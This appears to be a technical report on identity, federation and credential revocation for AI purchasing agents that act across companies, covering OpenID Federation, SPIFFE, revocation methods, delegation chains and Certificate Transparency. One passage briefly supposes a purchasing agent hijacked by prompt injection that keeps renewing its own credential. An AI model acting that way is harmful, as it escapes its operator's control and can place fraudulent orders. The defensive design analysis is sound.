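Agreements between every pair of *n* organizations add up as quickly as exchanges of private CAs' trust anchors. Each organization has *n* − 1 partners, and counting everyone's partners counts each agreement twice, so the total is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

With a hub that all members join, the total is *n*.

| Organizations | Pairwise agreements | Agreements with a hub |
|---|---|---|
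| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 31,996,000 | 8,000 |

The 1,001st member would need 1,000 new agreements in the pairwise system and one with a hub. Hubs can also join each other. If 80 national federations of 100 members each joined one central body, the total would be 8,000 + 80 = 8,080 agreements.

The sum overstates the burden on most companies, because most pairs of firms never trade. A supplier with 200 customers needs 200 agreements. The delay is a bigger problem, because the supplier needs another agreement before it can accept a new customer's first order.

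The hub gains considerable power in return. It decides who may join, what they must prove, what they pay and when they have to leave. In InCommon and eduGAIN, the hubs mainly publish signed lists of members' addresses and keys, and sign-ins then pass directly between members. Anyone who controlled the signing key could add a false university to the list. Some federations instead route every sign-in through a central server, which is simpler for members but lets the operator see who uses which service. A marketplace that did this for purchasing agents could learn how often each manufacturer buys from each supplier, and might be tempted to compete with them. Passport had the same problem, because it put a third party with its own interests in the middle of other companies' business.

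### Trust chains in OpenID Federation

OpenID Federation is a specification that lets members find and check each other through a chain of signed statements, so no one has to distribute a single large list. Italy uses it in its national digital identity system. Suppose the manufacturer belongs to a valve makers' association, which belongs to a national engineering federation. The supplier belongs to a different association but accepts the national federation as its trust anchor. When the purchasing agent's order arrives, the supplier's software would:

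1. fetch a statement from a standard address on manufacturer.example, in which the manufacturer lists its own keys and names the valve makers' association as its superior;
2. ask the association for a signed statement about the manufacturer, which includes the manufacturer's keys;
3. ask the national federation for a signed statement about the association;
4. check the signatures and expiry times, starting from the federation's key, which it already has.

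The signature checks form a chain:

Verify(*pk*(federation), statement about the association, *s*₁) = accept

Verify(*pk*(association), statement about the manufacturer, *s*₂) = accept

Verify(*pk*(manufacturer), the agent's credential, *s*₃) = accept

The manufacturer's own statement in step 1 only helps the software find the chain, because a fraudster could name any association as its superior. Step 2 would then fail because the association would have no statement about the fraudster.

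This resembles a browser's certificate chain, but each superior can also attach rules to everything below it. The national federation could restrict the association to vouching for names under particular domains, limit the number of further intermediates, or require certain signing algorithms. Lower levels can tighten these rules but not loosen them. Members can also carry *trust marks*, signed statements from approved bodies that a member meets some standard. An auditor might issue one to firms whose spending controls it has examined.

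The two firms would need no earlier contact, so this is the best fit among federation technologies for a first order. They would still need a common trust anchor, and an association that admitted members carelessly would make the trust chain less reliable for every supplier that accepts the national federation.

### Vouching for the purchasing agent

An agent can't easily use the sign-in described earlier, which assumes a person at a browser. Otsuka and colleagues rate SAML as architecturally incompatible with agents for this reason. They also doubt that systems requiring a person to approve each action can keep up with autonomous agents. Three newer approaches work without a browser.

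The first is the *identity assertion grant*, a form of token exchange that the identity company Okta promotes as "cross app access". The OAuth working group at the IETF adopted it as a draft in 2025. If the manufacturer and the supplier had already set up federated sign-in, an order could proceed as follows:

1. The purchasing manager signs in at the manufacturer's identity provider, and the agent's software receives a token for her.
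2. The software sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for an assertion addressed to the supplier.
3. The identity provider checks whether company policy lets this agent act for her at this supplier. If so, it signs an assertion that identifies the manager, the agent's software, the supplier and the requested access, and expires within minutes.
4. The supplier's authorization server checks the assertion and issues its own access token, which may allow less than the agent requested.
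5. The agent sends the order with that token.

The manufacturer's IT department can stop the agent in one place by refusing step 3, and the supplier learns that the agent acted for the manager. But the draft is mainly for applications that one company already uses and has connected to its identity provider. The supplier would have to register the manufacturer's identity provider and the agent's software before the first order. A scope such as "place orders" also has no price limit unless the two firms add one.

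SPIFFE, the system of short-lived credentials for running programs, is more mature. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it, gave it "graduated" status in 2022, a sign of wide production use. An organization running SPIFFE controls a *trust domain*, such as manufacturer.example, and the purchasing agent might have the identifier spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing. To federate, the supplier's administrators enter the manufacturer's trust domain and the address where it publishes its public keys. The supplier's software then fetches the keys regularly, so the manufacturer can replace them without asking anyone.

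The supplier accepts those keys only for identifiers in the manufacturer's own trust domain. This avoids a weakness of website certificates, which is that any certificate authority can issue one for any site. Each federation link is one-way, so the supplier can accept the manufacturer's agents without the manufacturer accepting the supplier's. But an administrator must approve each link between two organizations. Otsuka and colleagues also note that SPIFFE covers only identity, so the order would still need a separate spending token.

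The third approach comes from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group formed in 2024. Its drafts bind a program's identifier to a public key in a short-lived token, and the program signs a fresh proof with the matching private key for each request. A thief would therefore need the private key as well as the token, whereas the bearer tokens many agents carry today work for anyone who copies them. Nguyen and Husain already use WIMSE's token formats in their released software. A related draft, AIMS, was an individual submission to the group that applies this work to agents. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that its security sections were unfinished.

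All three approaches would work fairly well for the manufacturer's regular suppliers. With a new supplier, they would deliver the manufacturer's statement securely but give the supplier no reason to believe it.

### Peer authorities without a common root

Organizations can also federate without a shared root authority. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, eight organizations accepted each other's certificate authorities, and each authority could issue valid certificates only for its own organization, so an attacker who stole one key could not impersonate all eight. The organizations still needed a membership list and someone with the power to remove a member.

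If each member keeps its own list, the lists diverge, and a firm that one supplier has expelled for fraud can keep ordering from the others. If the members decide together, they need a voting rule. Suppose a committee has seven members and needs five votes for any change. An attacker would have to win over five members to admit a false firm, but only three to block its expulsion. Lowering the threshold to four would make both expulsion and false admission easier.

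OpenAgenet (OAN), a project from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, uses a committee of this kind. In Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, the committee votes on which organizations may run *registrars*, which admit agents, and *discovery nodes*, which help others find them. It records these decisions on a blockchain. A service called the Root then enforces them by issuing credentials to the approved organizations. A registrar or discovery node has authority only if both conditions hold:

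active status from the committee ∧ valid credential from the Root

The committee can suspend a registrar while its credential is still valid. Each registrar can admit agents only in its approved field, so one approved for manufacturing can't admit medical agents. To join, the manufacturer would prove to a registrar that it controls the agent's key. The Root would then check the registrar's work and sign a record of the agent. The supplier would check that record and then a signature covering the sender, the recipient, the order, the time and a random number.

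Two firms that had never met could use this system if both belonged to it. However, Xu notes that the registrar's credential establishes the manufacturer's legal identity only if the registrar's policy and the credential explicitly provide for it. The Root also has more power than the committee structure might suggest, because it makes the final decision on every agent. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) concedes that other members could not use cryptography to distinguish decisions made with a stolen Root key or by a captured committee from legitimate ones. The blockchain would record a captured committee's votes but would not show that they were illegitimate.

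OAN has one Root per trust domain, so a supplier in one domain could not yet use it to check an agent from another. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a monograph from November, still lists coordination between Roots as unfinished. The public pilot had 22,088 entries, and a single "Official Registrar" had admitted 86% of them. About three-quarters of all entries were MCP servers, which give agents access to tools and data, and only 4,724 were agent services. The pilot shows that the software can publish and find records at a modest scale, but it offers little evidence about how a committee of competing firms would behave.

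*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF from September, leaves each decision to the organization that owns the resource rather than to a committee. The supplier would define an order-taking agent in a signed template. It would then give the manufacturer a *grant* to start that agent, specifying what the agent may do, how many copies may run at once and when the grant expires. The supplier would have to sign the grant with two different keys. Its own certificate authority would issue the agent's certificate, containing the grant's number.

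The supplier can therefore cancel the grant without the manufacturer's cooperation and revoke every certificate that contains the grant's number. Reid and colleagues warn that organizations lose the ability to act unilaterally when they join a federation, but Trujillo's design preserves much of that ability for the supplier. Each organization also keeps its own audit records, so neither depends on the other's systems in a dispute.

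The drawbacks are the number of grants and the work required before the first order. Each grant runs in one direction, so 1,000 organizations that all wanted access to each other would need 999,000 grants (1,000 × 999). The supplier must issue a new grant whenever it changes the template. Both firms also need a way to check each other's certificates, and Trujillo offers three: a shared root, a public certificate authority, or a direct decision to trust the other firm's authority. The first two bring back a central party. Trujillo wrote all three known implementations and is looking for an independent one.

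The two designs also differ in what happens after a fraud. Under Trujillo's design, a supplier that has received a false order can cut off the buyer within minutes, but other suppliers don't find out and may be cheated next. In OAN, the Root can withdraw an agent's record for the whole domain. That protects the other suppliers, but if the Root withdrew an honest manufacturer's record by mistake, the manufacturer would lose access to all of them at once.

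## Revoking credentials

A supplier or federation that cuts off a fraudulent agent has to notify every system that might still accept the agent's credential. CAs and browser makers have struggled with the same task since the early web. A thief may copy a website's private key, or a domain may change hands, months before the certificate expires. *Revocation* withdraws the certificate early, but a browser that hasn't received the notice may still accept it.

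### Revocation lists and online checks

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a CA lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has withdrawn. A browser downloads the file and looks up the certificate it has just received. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 KB and the largest was 76 MB. Most lists expired within a day, so browsers would have had to keep downloading them.

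The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardized in 1999, lets a browser check one certificate's status with the CA and get a short signed response. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, recounts that the leading browsers took years to turn it on, so CAs had little reason to invest in the servers. When the traffic came, the servers were often slow or unreachable. In 2012, a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

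OCSP also showed the CA which site a person was visiting, and anyone watching the network could usually see it too. The answers could also be out of date, because CAs prepared them in advance, and those from the popular CAs that Ristić surveyed stayed valid for about seven days.

### When a check gets no answer

About 10% of OCSP checks fail because of network errors, according to a comment in Mozilla's *Sites serving revoked TLS certificates*. When a check fails, a browser can either reject the certificate (*hard-fail*) or accept it (*soft-fail*). Nearly all browsers chose to soft-fail. Hard-failing would block many honest sites and let an attacker take down thousands of sites by knocking one CA's OCSP servers offline.

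Unfortunately, soft-failing gives little protection against the people revocation is meant to stop:

1. To use a stolen website certificate, an attacker must intercept the victim's connection to the real site.
2. An attacker who can do that, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, can usually block the victim's connection to the CA as well.
3. The browser gets no answer and accepts the stolen certificate.

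In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A check that works 99% of the time doesn't help if the attacker can choose when it fails. Chrome stopped making most online checks that year. Liu and colleagues disagreed with the general move away from revocation. They preferred hard-failing, which they thought might push CAs to run more reliable servers, and noted that CAs could spread the load across existing content delivery networks.

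The case against online checks is weaker for a supplier receiving orders. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) makes an exception for signed programs and documents, because an attacker may be able to email one to a victim without controlling the victim's network. Similarly, a thief with the purchasing agent's key can send an order from anywhere, but would need a second attack to block the supplier's status check. The supplier can also hard-fail, holding any order whose status check gets no answer, because an order for valve housings can wait ten minutes, while a person loading a web page won't.

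### Stapled answers and pushed lists

With *OCSP stapling*, the website fetches the CA's answer and attaches it to the certificate. This removes most of the delay and the privacy leak. But an attacker with a stolen certificate can leave the answer off, and a browser that soft-fails will connect anyway. The attacker can also attach a favourable answer saved from before the revocation, which works until that answer expires.

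Another extension, Must-Staple, let a website owner mark its certificate so that browsers would reject it unless it came with a fresh answer. Firefox supported it, but Chrome and Safari did not. Ristić suspects this was because popular web servers supported stapling poorly. According to ISRG's *Ending OCSP*, Let's Encrypt set May 7, 2025 as the date it would start refusing requests for such certificates.

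Browser makers instead began sending users lists of revoked certificates in the background. To hide a revocation from a user, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment the list changes, which is much harder than blocking one check during an attack. Chrome's version, CRLSets, appeared in 2012. Firefox's OneCRL covers intermediate CA certificates and has about 1,600 entries, according to dctelf, a personal blog.

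These lists stayed small by leaving most revocations out. Langley had hoped to include only the urgent ones, but CAs mostly didn't label them. Roughly half of all revocations have no stated reason, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Some owners probably prefer not to admit that they lost a key.

CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, covers every revocation of a publicly logged certificate. It uses a compact filter that catches every revoked certificate but also flags some good ones by mistake. Mozilla knows from the public logs which certificates exist, so it can find these mistakes in advance and encode corrections in a second filter. Firefox downloads about 300 kB of this data a day, compared with 300 MB for one copy of all the original revocation lists. It updates the data every 12 hours and checks each certificate on the user's device, so no CA sees the visit.

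### Who revoked and who checked

The best evidence on how credential owners behave comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that became public in April 2014. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including the private key, and OpenSSL kept no record of the attack. Every affected website needed to patch its software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old one.

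In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues followed the certificates of the million most popular domains. Three weeks after the Heartbleed bug was announced, owners had replaced fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Of the owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, 60% did not revoke the old one, so anyone who had stolen its key could have kept using it. Revocations fell sharply at weekends. Certificate authorities had updated more than 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day, so the delay seems to have come mainly from the steps before a revocation reached a list.

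A year later, Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browsers and operating systems with a suite of 244 certificate set-ups. No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. Internet Explorer was the only desktop browser that ever refused a website's certificate because it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked. CRLSets contained 0.35% of revocations. According to the researchers, website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and since revocations were rare, browser makers had little reason to start checking.

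Revocation coverage is now very uneven. Firefox has nearly complete coverage on desktop, and Mozilla has been extending CRLite to Android. In Mozilla's 2025 comparison, Chrome's lists held about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, roughly 1%, and Chrome doesn't generally check online, according to Chromium's documentation. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020) points out that software other than browsers often ignores revocation altogether.

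### The turn to short lifetimes

Every browser already checks a certificate's expiry date, and an attacker can't block that check by cutting a connection. This is the main attraction of shorter lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
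|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that certificates become less reliable with age because they record facts as they stood on the day of issue. Revocation can't fix this alone, because somebody first has to notice that a fact has changed. The ballot therefore shortens certificate lifetimes. It also reduces how long a certificate authority (CA) may rely on an earlier domain check, eventually to 10 days. Twenty-five CAs voted in favour, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also supported it.

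Let's Encrypt has gone further by offering optional certificates that last 160 hours. In announcing them, McPherrin (2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*) called revocation an unreliable way to limit the damage from a stolen key. The default lifetime is still 90 days, but Let's Encrypt has committed to a maximum of 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

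Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and the cost of handling about 340 billion requests a month as another. Let's Encrypt now publishes only revocation lists, which browser makers process on their users' behalf. Google's CA planned to follow but postponed the change to May 1, 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

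The strongest objection came from TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained in the vote. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes it as calling the last step, from 100 days to 47, "too drastic" and warning that sites unable to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted HTTP. HTTP looks less attractive now that Chrome asks permission before opening unencrypted public sites, and automation tools such as ACME are common. Still, an organization without automation would have to renew each certificate by hand about eight times a year, and each missed renewal would take a site offline for most visitors.

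### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Let *D* be the time until someone detects the theft, *T* the lifetime the credential has left at that point, and *R* the time from detection until the relying party stops accepting the credential because of a revocation. Then:

*E* = *D* + min(*T*, *R*)

If the credential expires before anyone detects the theft, the window simply ends at expiry.

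Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's credential on the first day of its 47-day lifetime, and the manufacturer notices three days later. If the supplier receives revocations within 12 hours, the window for misuse is 3 + min(44, 0.5) = 3.5 days. If the supplier never checks for revocations, the window is 47 days.

Agents make these windows more damaging because they act quickly. The table ignores detection and assumes that no revocation gets through, so the thief can use the credential for its whole lifetime at 10 actions a minute. Shorter lifetimes limit this misuse but make the agent more vulnerable to issuer outages. The last column gives the longest outage the agent could withstand, assuming its software tries to renew the credential when a third of the lifetime remains.

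| Lifetime | Actions before expiry | Longest survivable outage |
|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 676,800 | 15.7 days |
| 160 hours | 96,000 | 53 hours |
| 1 hour | 600 | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 100 seconds |

Five-minute credentials need an issuer that is almost always available. A thousand agents that each renew two-thirds of the way through a credential's lifetime would make 432,000 requests a day, against about 32 with 47-day credentials. A ten-minute outage would stop all of them. This brings back the single point of failure that discouraged browser makers from rejecting certificates whenever a revocation check couldn't be completed. With short lifetimes, the agent needs the issuer to renew its credential, whereas before the relying party needed the issuer to check it. This is probably an improvement for a company that runs its own issuer, since its agents can renew over its internal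 network. It is riskier for thousands of companies that share one.

If each of the fifty actions were a $40,000 order, the total would be $2 million. A spending limit in the token helps only if somebody keeps a running total, because each of the 50 suppliers would see the $40,000 allowance as unused. The suppliers would have to check with the manufacturer before accepting an order, and they could learn of any revocation at the same time.

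Expiry also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent itself. If a prompt injection has taken over the purchasing agent, its software will keep renewing the credential until somebody notices and tells the issuer to stop. ImperialViolet described the same weakness on the web, where an attacker who controls a site can get new certificates from one CA after another while the owner revokes the old ones.

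A supplier that fetches the agent's public key from manufacturer.example needs no separate revocation service. The manufacturer revokes the key by deleting it from its file. *R* is then the time until the supplier refreshes its saved copy, perhaps an hour.

### What revocation leaves running

Revoking a website's certificate makes browsers refuse the site, if they check for revocation. Revoking an agent's credential does less, because the agent keeps running. It may still hold API keys for other services, or have an open session with a supplier that checked the credential only at the start. The operator has to shut down the process and cancel those keys separately. The kill switch address in Sharif's certificate profile is meant for shutting down the process, but somebody still has to use it and the agent's host has to carry out the request.

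Revocation doesn't undo actions already taken, either. By the time the manufacturer reports a false order, the supplier may have cut the metal. Otsuka and colleagues list irreversible actions taken at machine speed among the ways agents differ from earlier software. A supplier can reduce the damage by delaying the costly step after accepting an order. It could accept a first order at once, wait four hours, and check the credential again before cutting. This would catch any theft that the manufacturer detected and reported within those four hours, but would delay delivery.

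An agent can also retain authority through an access token that another organization issued. In the identity assertion grant described earlier, the supplier exchanges the manufacturer's short-lived assertion for an access token of its own. If that token lasts a day, the agent can keep placing orders for up to a day after the manufacturer stops signing assertions.

### A cascade through three credentials

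Delegation makes the problem worse. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a logistics company's freight agent to arrange delivery, and the freight agent passes part of the job to a broker's booking agent. Each signs a credential for the next:

| Credential | Signed by | Held by | Authority | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manufacturer | Purchasing agent | Spend $40,000 on housings and delivery | Friday, 5 p.m. |
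| B | Purchasing agent | Freight agent | Spend $2,000 on delivery | Thursday, 5 p.m. |
| C | Freight agent | Booking agent | Reserve one truck for $1,500 | Wednesday, noon |

At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the manufacturer discovers that someone has stolen the purchasing agent's key, and revokes A. The supplier checks A's status and stops taking orders a few minutes later. But a haulier that receives C may check only that the signatures match and the dates are current, in which case C will pass for another two hours. The freight agent can also keep signing new credentials like C until B expires on Thursday, 31 hours after the revocation, which is enough time for 18,600 actions at 10 a minute.

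To close the gap, the haulier would have to accept C only if the whole chain is still good:

valid(A) ∧ valid(B) ∧ valid(C)

The haulier would need evidence of the date from somebody else, such as a timestamping service or a log, to honour anything the purchasing agent delegated before 10 a.m., which might seem fairer. The date on a delegation isn't enough, because the thief has the agent's signing key and can sign a new version of B and date it 9 a.m.

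Checking the whole chain takes three successful status checks. If each check fails 10% of the time, as OCSP checks did, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9³, or about 73%. A haulier that hard-failed would hold up more than a quarter of honest bookings, at least until it tried again. The purchasing agent may also have shut down an hour after signing B, so the manufacturer would have to run a status service for agents that no longer exist.

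Passing the revocation down the chain avoids the three checks, but the delays add up. If the logistics company hears about A after *R*₁, the broker about B after *R*₂ and the haulier about C after *R*₃, the haulier stops accepting C only after:

*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃

If each step takes five minutes, the total is 15 minutes. The total could be more than 24 hours if the logistics company updates its records once a day.

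It would be simpler to put A's serial number in every credential derived from it, much as Trujillo's certificates carry the number of the grant behind them. The haulier could then look up one number. This works only if every credential must contain the number and the haulier rejects any that lack it. Giving A a short lifetime would also help, provided that no delegated credential may outlast its parent. If A lasted an hour, B and C would expire within that hour too, but the manufacturer would have to renew the whole chain while delivery was under way.

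On the web, revocation can fail when more than one chain leads to the same certificate authority (CA). A cross-signed CA, as Let's Encrypt was at first, has several versions of its certificate, each signed by a different issuer. Hiller and colleagues found cases where revoking one version left others in place, so certificates from a distrusted CA remained valid. The complexity also led to some overly broad revocations. Both errors could occur with the booking agent if it works for several manufacturers. Revoking the authority it has from one manufacturer should not affect its bookings for the others, but the agent must not use their authority to finish the cancelled job.

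### Shared security signals

Companies that already federate can warn each other directly. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, completed in 2025, defines signed messages that one company sends to another that subscribes, reporting security events such as a session ending or a credential changing. The manufacturer's identity provider could notify every subscribed supplier within seconds that the purchasing agent's key had leaked. Suppliers would not have to query the manufacturer about each order, so the manufacturer would learn less about their activity.

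The recipient of a message about an event decides how to respond. One supplier might cancel every open order from the agent, while another might only ask a person to review new ones. The agent's firm and each supplier would need to agree in advance which events require which response, especially for orders already in production.

As with OCSP, silence is ambiguous, because a supplier that has received no warning can't tell whether nothing is wrong or the connection has broken. The framework lets recipients request a test message, so the supplier could pause new orders whenever a test goes unanswered for, say, ten minutes. The larger limitation is that the supplier has to subscribe beforehand. It has no subscription when an unknown manufacturer places a first order, so the credential itself would need to list where to check its status.

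### Who may order a revocation

The operator usually has the best claim to revoke its agent's credential, since it knows what it authorized and may be the first to notice that a key was stolen. It should be able to revoke at any hour without giving a reason, because a delay helps only the thief. But a fraudulent operator won't revoke its own agent's credential, and an honest one may lack the means. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes website owners whose hosting platform obtains certificates for them and holds the private keys. These owners generally can't revoke the certificates directly. A manufacturer that rents its purchasing agent from a software company could be in the same position, so its contract should give it a way to revoke the credential without the vendor's help.

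The issuer can withdraw a credential for everyone at once. Certificate authorities (CAs) have to revoke website certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances, but the CA/Browser Forum concedes that they don't consistently meet this deadline, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. Revocation can take a paying customer's site offline, which gives a CA a reason to wait. An issuer of agent credentials would have the same reason to wait if its customer were a large manufacturer whose factories depended on those agents.

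A supplier can always refuse an agent's orders, but, as with Trujillo's grants, that leaves other suppliers exposed. If one supplier's complaint were enough to revoke the agent's credentials everywhere, though, a competitor could stop the manufacturer's purchasing with a false report. When someone proves that the agent's private key has leaked by signing a test message with it, as the researcher did with eMudhra's keys, the issuer can revoke at once. Complaints about defective goods or unpaid bills take longer to judge, so a short suspension with a right of appeal seems better than either permanent revocation or waiting for a court.

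Somebody also has to pay for a mistaken revocation. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. If an issuer wrongly revoked an agent's credential and stopped a manufacturer's production line, the manufacturer would probably have to rely on its contract with the issuer. The supplier that lost the $40,000 order might have no contract with the issuer at all.

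## Detecting wrongly issued credentials

Nobody can revoke a credential until someone notices it is bad. If a CA wrongly certifies a fraudster's key in the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer may not learn of it until an invoice for 5,000 housings arrives. If the fraudster only wanted to read confidential messages, there would be no invoice, and the two firms might never find out.

Google introduced Certificate Transparency (CT) after several such incidents on the web, including the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar. CT puts certificates in public logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

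### How Certificate Transparency works

When a CA issues a website certificate for manufacturer.example, it goes through these steps:

1. The CA sends a preliminary version of the certificate to two or more public logs.
2. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set period, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps in the final certificate.
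4. A visitor's browser checks the signatures on the timestamps and refuses the connection if there are too few.
5. Services called *monitors* read the new log entries and alert the manufacturer to any certificate for its domain.

A timestamp is only a promise, so outsiders need a way to check that the operator kept it. Each log is therefore a *Merkle tree*, a structure in which one short value depends on every entry. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. For a log of four certificates, with ‖ meaning "joined to":

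*h*₁ = *H*(*c*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*c*₂), *h*₃ = *H*(*c*₃), *h*₄ = *H*(*c*₄)

*a* = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *b* = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*)

The operator signs the root. An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the tree. For *c*₃, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *a*. Anyone with the certificate can then compute *h*₃, *b* and the root, and compare the result with the signed root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* certificates. For a billion certificates, which is slightly fewer than 2³⁰, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

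A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has added entries without changing or deleting old ones. If the log grows from four certificates to eight, and *d* is the hash covering the new four, then:

new root = *H*(old root ‖ *d*)

A monitor that kept the old root needs only *d* to check this. If the operator had removed *c*₃, the two sides wouldn't match.

A dishonest operator could still maintain two trees and show the manufacturer the one without the false certificate. Each tree would pass every check, so people could detect this only by comparing the roots they had received. Hardman notes in *Where Trust Bottoms Out* that protocols for making this comparison were never widely used. One obstacle is privacy, because a browser that asks an outsider about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. In practice, the main protection is requiring timestamps from at least two logs,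 so a CA would need several accomplices to hide a certificate.

### What browsers enforce

Chrome requires Certificate Transparency (CT) logging for every certificate issued after April 2018, and Apple followed that October, according to *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020). Firefox and Edge now enforce CT as well. Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing it when the browser is 70 days out of date, according to agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Order-processing software that checked timestamps would also need regular updates, because the set of accepted logs changes.

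Enforcement gave CAs a strong reason to log their certificates, because the main browsers reject unlogged ones. The logs that Google tracks grew from about 3 billion entries to more than 7.5 billion during 2019.

Logging reveals wrongly issued certificates but doesn't prevent them. Log operators don't check whether the applicant controls the domain, so a wrongly issued certificate gets valid timestamps like any other. A fraudster can also use it immediately, up to a day before the entry has to appear in the log.

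### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up domain names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who held the private key for one of these certificates and could intercept traffic could have posed as the service to software that trusted Fina.

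Fina issued the first certificate on February 18, 2024, and the first public report came more than 18 months later, on September 1, 2025. Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them, but one stayed valid for over 100 days. Three were still valid on September 3, when Zhang (2025) described them in *Incident Report* on a Mozilla mailing list.

Microsoft's root store and an EU trust service accepted Fina. Android, Apple, Chrome and Mozilla did not, so their users were safe under default settings. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare could not verify.

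Cloudflare was well placed to notice the certificates, since it operates CT logs and sells customers a service that monitors them. It says it failed in three ways: its monitoring didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, it filtered alerts too little for staff to keep up with reviewing them by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because of the noise. Outsiders reported the certificates through its vulnerability programme on September 2 and 3, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare began to investigate only after a message on a public mailing list.

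Fina should also have noticed the mis-issued certificates. In the CA's incident report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains that Fina's internal audits concentrated on certificates customers had requested and gave too little attention to test certificates. Fina labelled the incident "Self Reported", although it had learned of the problem from Cloudflare and Microsoft.

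The discovery also involved some luck. Most programs that look up domain names don't require timestamps, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well in those that trusted Fina. Once people started reading Fina's log entries, they found more mistakes by the next day, including a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and domain names containing spaces.

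A log therefore needs a reader who has a reason to care and gets few enough alerts to act on them. Cloudflare had the reason but too many alerts. The manufacturer, with a handful of domains, could do better by keeping a list of every certificate it requests and having software compute:

suspicious certificates = logged certificates − requested certificates

A person would then look only at what remains. The list would have to include certificates that hosting companies obtain for the manufacturer, or false alarms would soon pile up here too.

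### Making logging part of issuance

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (MTCs) reverse the order of signing and logging. In CT, a CA signs a certificate and sends it to logs that other organizations run. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, an IETF draft, have each CA keep a log of everything it issues. Issuance then works as follows:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it does now.
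2. It adds an entry to its log and signs the new state of the tree.
3. Other organizations, called *cosigners*, check that the log has only grown, and add their own signatures. Some also keep a full copy of the log.
4. The CA assembles the certificate from the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

An entry has to be in the tree before the certificate can exist, so nobody has to promise to add it within 24 hours. Someone who stole the CA's key could still issue a false certificate. But if browsers also require a signature from an organization that copies the log, the thief would have to let that organization copy the entry.

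The immediate reason for the change is that quantum computers could eventually forge today's signatures, and the replacements are much larger. A current signature can take 64 bytes, while one under the new ML-DSA-44 standard takes 2,420. At that size, a certificate's own signature and those on its two CT timestamps would total 7,260 bytes. With MTCs, one signature covers a whole batch of certificates. A browser that has already downloaded recent tree hashes can accept a certificate with no signatures, because the inclusion proof is enough.

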